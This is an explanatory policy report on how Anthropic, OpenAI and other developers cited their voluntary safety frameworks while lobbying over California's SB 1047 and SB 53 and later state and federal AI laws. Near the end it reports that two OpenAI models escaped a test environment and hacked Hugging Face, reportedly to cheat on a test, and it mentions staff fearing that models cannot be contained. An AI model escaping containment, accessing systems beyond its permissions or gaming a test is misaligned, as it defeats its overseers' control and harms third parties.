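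On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report cited more than two dozen sources. Some of them considered the models impossible to contain or control even during internal tests, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful ones.

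OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. It paused the general release of new advanced models that month, as one would expect if staff concerns influence the company. But its managers could have made the same decision from the test results alone.

These employees doubted whether any available safeguards would be enough, which is a more basic worry than whether the company had followed its framework. Keeping models internal would also make staff more important witnesses, because customers and most outside researchers couldn't test the models.

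### A check on the company, or a supply of talent?

Optimists think safety-minded employees hold a developer to its policy because the company needs them, they know what is happening, and they can embarrass it by leaving. The superalignment case partly supports this view, since OpenAI lost two prominent researchers and a good deal of trust. But the departures didn't restore the computing power or save the team.

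When an employee resigns in protest, the company also loses a critic who could have kept watching. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation can decline faster when the people who care most about quality leave first. A developer whose most worried researchers keep resigning might end up with a calmer workforce that provides a weaker check on the company. Employees can speak bluntly and stay, as Hubinger did, though someone less senior might not feel as safe doing so.

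Critics suspect that safety policies mainly draw talented people into work that speeds up AI. Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and worked on making its models more capable. Safety research can also speed up AI. In 2017 a team that included Amodei and Leike published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method was partly meant to make AI safer, and it later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

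Anthropic's hiring after it weakened the RSP fits the critics' view somewhat better. Six months after it dropped the general pause commitment, the company had more than 500 open positions, and applicants were still paying coaches to help them get hired. If the commitment had been essential to Anthropic's appeal, recruiting should have become noticeably harder. But many applicants may never have read the policy, and others may have accepted Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would do little good.

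Both effects are probably real and may involve the same people, but the existing data can't show which is larger. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. That difference could reflect pay, growth or better management as well as safety.

Developers could gather better evidence by asking new hires why they joined and what job they would otherwise have taken. If most would have gone to another leading AI company, the framework mainly moves talent between rivals, but if many would have stayed in universities or worked outside AI, it adds to the workforce building the technology. New hires' later roles also matter, because some people join for safety and end up working on products.

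To learn whether staff are an effective check, researchers could compare resignations before and after February 2026, counting safety researchers separately from other staff. They could also survey employees anonymously about whether they would report a violation and whether they expect managers to act on it. The most useful evidence would be the number of complaints that staff have made under the RSP and how many of them delayed a launch or changed a safeguard.

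## How were the frameworks used in the fight over California's SB 1047?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to have a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then several developers had published their own frameworks, and many more had promised governments that they would test their models for severe risks.

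People on both sides of the bill cited these promises but drew different conclusions from them. Some argued that the promises proved a law was feasible, while others argued that they made a state law unnecessary. Anthropic argued that companies should decide what their frameworks contain. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that the state should hold companies to what they had already promised.

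### What the bill required

SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop AI systems, while most state AI bills of the time dealt with what the systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It covered new models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, and roughly ten times as much computing power as any model then in existence. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

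The bill called a safety framework a safety and security protocol, or SSP. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June required a developer to write one before it started training. The SSP had to name the tests the developer would run, the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and the procedure for changing the SSP. It also had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm.

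A company could put all of that in a voluntary framework, but the bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. From 2028, they would need a certificate from an outside auditor. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' annual certifications, accredit the auditors and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold.

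In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a milder version of the bill. It dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave some of the Division's powers to the existing Government Operations Agency. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would send their safety plans to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

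The amended bill also required "reasonable care" instead of reasonable assurance. The test became whether the developer had taken the precautions a sensible company would have taken, rather than whether there were good grounds for confidence that its model was safe enough. Courts routinely apply this test in negligence cases, so it was more familiar and probably easier to meet.

According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the amendments meant the attorney general could no longer sue a company over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, but could still seek to make it stop a dangerous activity.

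The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and the Senate then gave final approval 29 to 9.

### Anthropic's two uses of the RSP

On 23 July, before those amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if legislators made all its proposed changes. It agreed with the bill's sponsors on the basic problem, that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

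The RSP was Anthropic's main evidence that developers could reasonably meet the bill's central requirement. The company said it had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it both effective and "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It described SSPs as "broadly similar in spirit" to the RSP and to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic. Anthropic's account helped the bill's supporters, because industry groups had been calling the requirements impractical or even impossible.

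Anthropic then used its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to argue that the state shouldn't prescribe what a developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) contains. It wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP and that the first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". It called such policies "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules might lock the industry into poor practices. In its view, a company should have to publish an SSP but be free to choose its contents and revise them as it learned.

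A policy can be worth having while the company is still working it out, so these arguments are compatible, though each weakens the other a little. If a year's experience was too little to show legislators what a good policy looks like, it was also weak evidence that Anthropic's policy was effective, and only Anthropic had assessed whether it was.

A policy is also less of a burden when nobody can sue over it. Anthropic disclosed the late and incomplete tests of the RSP's first year in a note on its website, but under the original bill they could have led to a dispute with the state. Anthropic's experience showed that a large developer could manage a flexible SSP, but it was weaker evidence about the stricter bill that Wicks's committee was considering.

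#### What Anthropic wanted to remove and keep

Anthropic called its alternative a "deterrence" approach. The state would mostly stay out of a company's way until something went badly wrong, and the company would then face liability. To get there, it asked legislators to remove or narrow several powers:

- **Lawsuits before harm.** The state could still sue a developer that failed to write, publish or carry out an SSP, made materially false statements about one, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. It could not sue because it thought the SSP was inadequate.
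- **The Frontier Model Division.** Anthropic wanted to abolish it, arguing that it would have broad powers and no first-hand experience of building advanced models.
- **Deletion of a model.** A court could order a developer to lock up a few secure copies of the model's weights, but not to destroy them all.
- **Criminal penalties.** The bill would no longer mention them, or perjury.
- **Whistleblower protections.** These would cover employees who reported false statements about an SSP or failures to follow it, but not contractors, and not employees with wider worries about a model.

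It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and for the removal of rules on pricing and on cloud computing companies' customers.

The narrower whistleblower protection is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. If companies are free to write their own SSPs, an employee's most important warning may be that the company is following a bad one. Anthropic said it was concerned that broad protections would encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets. Such complaints would do real damage, but little compared with the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

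Anthropic wanted the bill to keep developers liable for actual catastrophes. If a defect in a developer's SSP contributed to a disaster, the developer would share responsibility, even if a terrorist had used its model to carry out the attack. Anthropic noted that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a similar attack, because the maker can't realistically prevent one. An AI developer, by contrast, can train its model to refuse. Accepting this liability was a significant concession, since companies rarely agree voluntarily to be held liable for what their customers do.

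Liability works best when the company can pay for the damage. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Anthropic had taken $6 billion in investment from Google and Amazon by August 2024. The company could probably have paid for a disaster near the bill's $500 million minimum, but not for a pandemic. A firm has little financial reason to guard against losses far beyond its own worth, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Anthropic's proposal would therefore have given developers the least incentive to prevent the worst disasters, which were the main reason for the bill.

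A second difficulty with Anthropic's plan is that a court would compare a company's SSP with best practice, which would come from the SSPs that companies had written. The legal standard would rise if rivals competed to write stronger policies, as Anthropic hoped, but if they all wrote weak ones, a weak SSP would be a good defence.

#### The letter to the governor

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. It still worried that the state might use its influence over auditors, or its power to seek court orders, to impose detailed rules before any harm had occurred, but it expected these burdens to be manageable if the state acted with restraint.

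Amodei was more frank about voluntary frameworks than Anthropic had been in July. He said that some companies still had no framework and that others had been vague about theirs. Nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its plan or test results, he said, and the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans". He added that even with full transparency, a company could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

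That concession applies to the RSP too. In July Anthropic had cited its own success with the policy as evidence, but in August it acknowledged that outsiders couldn't check such claims. It sensibly concluded that a law should at least require companies to have an SSP and be honest about it. This moved Anthropic partway towards Wiener's view that the law should set a minimum.

People read Amodei's letter to Newsom in opposite ways. The day after he wrote it, Silicon Republic listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents. The bill's sponsors later cited Anthropic as believing the bill was good on balance.

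### OpenAI and the White House commitments

OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. The letter, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published eight months earlier. OpenAI (2024) cited the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills it supported in Congress. It wanted the federal government to regulate advanced models because the risks, such as biological weapons, were matters of national security. It thought states should work on narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

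The omission may have been tactical. The Preparedness Framework covers many of the same dangers as an SSP, and a legislator reminded of it might have asked why OpenAI couldn't be required to do what it was already doing voluntarily. But the omission may also have been innocent, since Kwon's argument was about which government should make the rules, and a company's internal policy has little bearing on that.

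OpenAI also made the commitments sound more official than they were. It wrote that it had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which it said included a series of voluntary commitments. Companies don't sign executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. OpenAI and other developers had made their voluntary commitments three months before the order. A reader who didn't know this could easily have concluded that OpenAI was already subject to federal safety regulation.

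The federal alternative was also fragile. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* noted in August 2024 that the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In its own letter of 21 August, Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but feared that Congress wouldn't act in time.

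Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That was roughly right, although OpenAI did object to having state agencies enforce SSPs. Wiener had already pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he recommended something stricter, a government licence for advanced models. Altman was talking about a federal licence, so OpenAI was at least consistent about who should regulate it.

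### The trade associations

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill, and its use of the voluntary commitments changed as the bill advanced. In a letter of 8 May, also signed by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), the coalition complained that SB 1047 was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". It asked legislators to wait until NIST, the federal standards agency, had finished its guidance, after which safety and security protocols tied to NIST's standards "could be considered".

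Before the Assembly vote, the coalition presented the commitments as part of the solution. It told legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* that many of its members had signed them because they wanted a national approach instead of a patchwork of state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the commitments again in its 6 September veto request, as proof that its members supported responsible innovation. It also offered to support "something similar in California" the following year, through an executive order or a new bill.

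The coalition was right in May that SB 1047 required more than the companies had promised, especially in its audits and penalties. Its later argument, that the companies' pledge meant the state could safely do without a law, was much weaker because the coalition gave no evidence that the companies were keeping the pledge.

Companies could also take one position in their own name and another through a trade association. TechNet, a technology lobby group, signed the coalition's request for a veto sixteen days after Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lovely reported that TechNet's members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Members don't control everything a trade association does, and Anthropic may have objected, but the request could still have made the industry look more united than it was.

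Other groups denied that the danger was real. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the bill's critical harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. NetChoice is a trade association whose members included Google. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework to prepare for such harms, an effort that would have been largely wasted if NetChoice was right.

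### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta each sent legislators a long letter. In the passage LAist quoted, Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. That argument is about business conditions and would apply equally whether or not Google had a safety framework. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law.

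Meta disputed that developers already knew how to do what the bill required. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said industry and governments were still working out which tests and frameworks to use. Meta also feared being held liable for what others did with its models, because it publishes the weights of many of them for anyone to download and modify.

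Only a month before, Meta had promised at the Seoul summit to publish its own protocol for testing models for severe risks. Sherman's point was still fair, because a company can promise to develop tests before the industry has agreed on any. The lack of agreed benchmarks is a good reason to let companies experiment, but it is also a reason to doubt how much their voluntary promises guaranteed, since nobody could say what result would count as passing.

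### Holding companies to their word

Wiener centred his case on the companies' promises. On 11 August, he wrote to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who opposed the bill, that the bill's main purpose was to make the largest developers perform tests "that they have repeatedly committed to perform" (Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). He wrote that the public should not have to rely on voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce. According to the NZ Herald, he also told reporters that the heads of Meta, Google and OpenAI "have volunteered to testing and that's what this bill asks them to do".

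Wiener was right that the bill would turn the companies' promises on testing into law. This argument was good politics, because it forced opponents to explain why they objected to their own promises, but it understated what the bill would do. The bill would also require audits, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and allow lawsuits by the attorney general. Nobody had volunteered for these, and the industry's main complaints were about this enforcement.

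In legislative hearings, he made the better argument for enforcement that nobody knew who would run the companies in one year or five, or what pressure they would be under to make a profit. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general pause commitment partly supports this argument. SB 1047 might not have prevented that decision, because it let developers revise their SSPs. But the version that the Assembly committee analysed in June would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a company couldn't have escaped that ban by revising its SSP.

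The committee's staff were more sceptical than Wiener, writing that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Compliance would cost developers little if those claims were true, and the state had all the more reason to step in if they were false.

#### What employees told legislators

Current and former employees of AI companies gave legislators evidence that outsiders couldn't. The committee opened its June analysis with a letter from these employees, who warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to change this. Safety frameworks are part of that governance, since in 2024 the companies wrote and enforced them alone.

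One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI that year. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. He told LAist that when money and reputation were at stake, he didn't think the company "should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". He believed SB 1047 would have either prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly.

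The incident happened before OpenAI had the Preparedness Framework, and Kokotajlo was already a critic of the company when he spoke about it. It is still the most specific evidence anyone in the debate offered on whether developers follow their own rules. None of the companies that cited voluntary commitments in their letters offered comparable evidence of keeping them.

On 9 September a larger group of employees urged Newsom to sign. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms and to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories included Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three advocacy groups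 that sponsored the bill counted more than 120 supporters among employees of the leading developers.

That was a small share of the workforce, and only people who agreed with the bill had a reason to sign. The statement matters mainly because of what the signatories knew. OpenAI had left its own testing out of its letter, while some people familiar with such work were telling the governor that it could be done. Lovely also heard from a researcher at a leading company whose safety colleagues seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter" of July. He didn't name the researcher, so it is hard to know how common that annoyance was.

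Magic, the small developer whose policy Anthropic had cited in July, is also on the sponsors' list of supporters, so a company could evidently have a framework and also want the state to require one.

### Four conclusions from the same promises

| Conclusion | Who argued for it |
|---|---|
| Developers' experience shows that a law is feasible | Anthropic, the Assembly committee's staff and, without citing a framework, the employees who wrote in September |
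| Voluntary commitments and federal work make a state law unnecessary | OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce coalition |
| Companies should decide what their frameworks contain | Anthropic; Meta made the related point that nobody had agreed on the tests |
| The law should enforce what companies have promised | Wiener, the Assembly committee's staff and, in part, Anthropic in August |

The people who called a law feasible and those who called it unnecessary both assumed that responsible developers were already testing their models. They disagreed about what a law would add. It would add rather little for a developer that kept its promises and meant to continue. Most of its value lay in covering developers that had no framework, developers that ignored theirs, and developers whose next chief executive might care less.

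Opponents also had to explain how the bill could be both redundant and ruinous. If companies were already doing the work, a duty to do it should have cost them little. The Chamber's coalition answered that the heavy costs would come from liability for other people's misuse of a model. That position is coherent, but it makes the developers' frameworks and commitments irrelevant, because they covered testing and safeguards, while the coalition's objection was largely about who would pay if those failed.

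Anthropic's argument for flexibility was stronger because a legislature could easily have required the wrong tests. In 2024 nobody knew which tests would best detect a dangerous model, and a law that locked in that year's methods might have done harm. The amended bill largely met this concern by letting each company choose the details of its SSP. There was still the question of how to deal with a company that chose badly, and Anthropic's answer relied heavily on waiting until a catastrophe happened.

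Wiener's approach of turning voluntary promises into legal duties could lead developers to promise less. SB 1047 reduced this risk by covering every developer above the threshold, including those that had promised nothing. But a developer that expected to defend its SSP in court would still have had a reason to write it vaguely.

### What Newsom relied on

Newsom used none of the four arguments directly. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention any company's framework or the commitments to the White House. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics of the frameworks had raised a similar worry about the companies' own policies. Newsom also objected that the bill took no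 account of whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting.

He explicitly rejected two arguments against the bill, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. A "California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress failed to act. This was nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had asked him to accept. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences, which is nearer to Wiener's position than to the Chamber's.

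Newsom's veto message does include some of the opponents' other points. The Chamber's coalition had complained that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, and Newsom based much of his case on the same objection. He also praised the federal guidance that the coalition wanted California to wait for. He insisted that regulation must keep pace with the technology, which resembles Anthropic's call for adaptable rules, although Anthropic thought the amended bill was flexible enough to be worth having.

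Newsom's veto message gives little support to the idea that voluntary frameworks persuaded him to do without a law, but we can't tell from a public justification which letters or private conversations changed his mind. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". If she was right, the industry's money and its warnings about the state's economy may have mattered more than its safety promises.

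In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these concerns while legislators could still amend it. He called the developers' commitments "admirable" but repeated that nobody could enforce them. After the veto, Newsom convened experts to advise on regulating the most advanced models, and Wiener tried again with SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

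## How have developers used their frameworks in lobbying since the SB 1047 veto?

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the first. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic supported the bill and cited its RSP as evidence that companies already worked this way. OpenAI asked California to accept other agreements instead, then changed its mind in 2026 and called for a stricter law. By the end of that year both companies wanted binding national rules, and an adviser to President Trump was accusing Amodei of seeking rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

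### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also report on its risk assessments when it releases a model, tell the authorities about critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if the threat is imminent), and protect employees who report dangers. The California Legislature's staff analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), describes this as a "very light-touch approach." The state sets no standard that a framework has to meet.

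A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law made voluntary promises enforceable, as Wiener had wanted, but let companies decide what to promise, as Anthropic had wanted. The fine is small for companies the size of Anthropic, which took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

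Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, and OpenAI set out its protocols under the law in what CIO Dive calls its governance framework. The law's fine would most naturally apply to these compliance documents, so a developer could advertise a more ambitious policy than the one the state enforces. SB 53 limits this by banning misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

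The bill was stronger in July 2025, when the version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) included annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether each developer was following its own protocol. Amendments on 5 September removed the audits and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They let companies send the state confidential summaries of some internal risk assessments instead of publishing them. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. Politico, as cited by KQED, described "apparent input from OpenAI" and others in the amendments.

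Losing the audits probably mattered most, because without them the attorney general will usually learn that a developer has broken its framework only if the developer admits it or an employee reports it.

### Existing practice as an argument for the law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after those amendments. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named the RSP first and noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. Amodei similarly told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that Anthropic was growing fast while doing this testing, so other large companies could do it too.

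Anthropic's framework helped to pass SB 53. Anthropic was the first major developer to support the bill, while large business groups still opposed it, and its experience directly countered claims that the requirements were impractical. Senator Scott Wiener's office used the frameworks in the same way, writing in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

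Anthropic also gave up fairly little by endorsing the law, because the law formalized practices the company already followed. It did call for the law to go further, including by requiring more detail about developers' tests and letting regulators update the rules. In 2024 it had warned against detailed rules.

Anthropic also warned that without a law, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. Five months later, it dropped its own general pause commitment. SB 53, the law Anthropic wanted, didn't prevent this because it doesn't require a framework to contain a pause commitment. The law can still make such a retreat public. The July version of the bill would have required a developer to publish any important change to its protocol, with a justification, within 30 days.

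#### The trade groups

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In the long passages that legislative staff reproduced, the groups did not cite the voluntary commitments that the Chamber's coalition had relied on in 2024. Those commitments were a weak argument against SB 53, which required little beyond what companies said they were already doing.

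They objected instead to the bill's penalties and coverage. They wrote that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and that companies should get at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also complained that the bill ignored small developers with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. This criticism was reasonable, and Newsom's experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But it was in tension with the industry's other complaint, that regulation burdens small companies.

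Anthropic again supported a bill, SB 53, that its trade association TechNet wanted to change. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* reports that Anthropic was still a TechNet member. The Chamber of Progress, which The Verge describes as representing Amazon, Meta and Google, opposed SB 53 outright. A Meta spokesperson wouldn't tell ArcaMax whether the company opposed any particular bill awaiting Newsom's decision, but said that states had proposed many badly written ones.

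### A signature in place of compliance

On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) also proposed accepting a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models for national security risks.

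The letter mentions neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework. As in 2024, OpenAI relied on its agreements with governments rather than its own policy. It also described itself as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", although the nonprofit controlled a very large business.

The proposal had a fair argument behind it. A developer that had written a safety plan for Europe would gain little from writing another for California, and a state can't match a federal agency's access to classified information. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

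But Lehane proposed that signing should count whether or not the company then did what it had agreed to. Signing also wouldn't have replaced SB 53's public disclosure, because European rules have companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California makes companies publish them. And SB 53 never required the state to test models, so California's lack of expertise was mostly irrelevant. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a hostile commentary on the letter by nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to pick the easiest regulator. That is a harsh reading of OpenAI's motives, but it accurately describes the proposal's likely effect.

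Newsom signed SB 53 without the exemption OpenAI wanted for companies that had signed the European code. OpenAI had cited the code as a reason for California to do less. Meta couldn't have used the exemption because it had refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty.

### Immunity in exchange for a framework

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have made a published framework far more valuable to developers. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report before release, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, and more than $1 billion in property damage.

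OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a developer with a published protocol could have avoided liability if it had been careless but not reckless. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which was consistent with the company's support for liability in 2024.

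Large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so Illinois would have given them immunity for something they were doing anyway. Supporters of such a shield could say that it rewards companies for disclosing their plans, but of all the ways developers have used frameworks in politics, this comes closest to using one as a substitute for responsibility.

Illinois later enacted another bill, SB 315, which requires outside safety audits. OpenAI supported that one too.

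### State laws and federal preemption

Federal preemption occurs when a federal law or policy overrides state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed the moratorium's defeat.

Amodei cited the frameworks in arguing for a national law. In the New York Times in June 2025, he called the moratorium too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. He said the standard would codify what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing under their policies, and accepted that it could then supersede state laws. His proposal would have replaced state rules with similar federal ones, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them. President Trump revived preemption in December 2025 with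 an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order mainly cited the burden of having 50 sets of rules, not any claim that developers were regulating themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI promoted "reverse federalism", a gentler route to uniformity in which states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Each law would require a documented safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane cited New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in 2025, as proof that California's approach could work elsewhere. OpenAI therefore supported the act more for the sake of consistency between states than because of its own framework.

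Lehane also warned against "policy creep" and said states shouldn't take on national security risks or highly technical reviews. If legislators followed this advice, the three elements would be the maximum requirements as well as the minimum. He was more flexible by September, writing that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

OpenAI's proposal for Congress, the *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require CAISI to evaluate advanced models before release. But the agency couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if the agency missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out. An understaffed agency would therefore delay a dangerous model only briefly.

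### From publishing plans to slowing down

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei compared the proposal to aircraft inspections, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. Two years earlier, the company had asked California to drop its plan for an AI regulator.

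Amodei wrote that earlier measures had "felt like all that was possible", but that Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking, had since shown that AI was a tool of "global and national strategic consequence".

OpenAI's shift came after two of its models escaped a secure test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on a test. A month later OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request was narrow but relevant, because the incident had happened before the models' release.

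OpenAI finally used its framework in its lobbying on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work that it couldn't make safe, "as required per our preparedness framework". But he complained that leading developers "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and said the situation called for more than voluntary commitments. He was using the framework as evidence of OpenAI's good faith while arguing that a law was needed because such frameworks are voluntary.

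Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported" without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it. He did acknowledge that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four other California bills it was now backing.

#### The September proposals

In September, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws, asked developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Under it, developers would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, the legislators said the agreement would not replace legislation.

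Wiener had argued in 2024 that the public shouldn't rely on voluntary commitments, but was now asking for one. This one differed in that third parties would verify it. It would also apply across the industry, which would answer Anthropic's objection that a company pausing alone achieves little.

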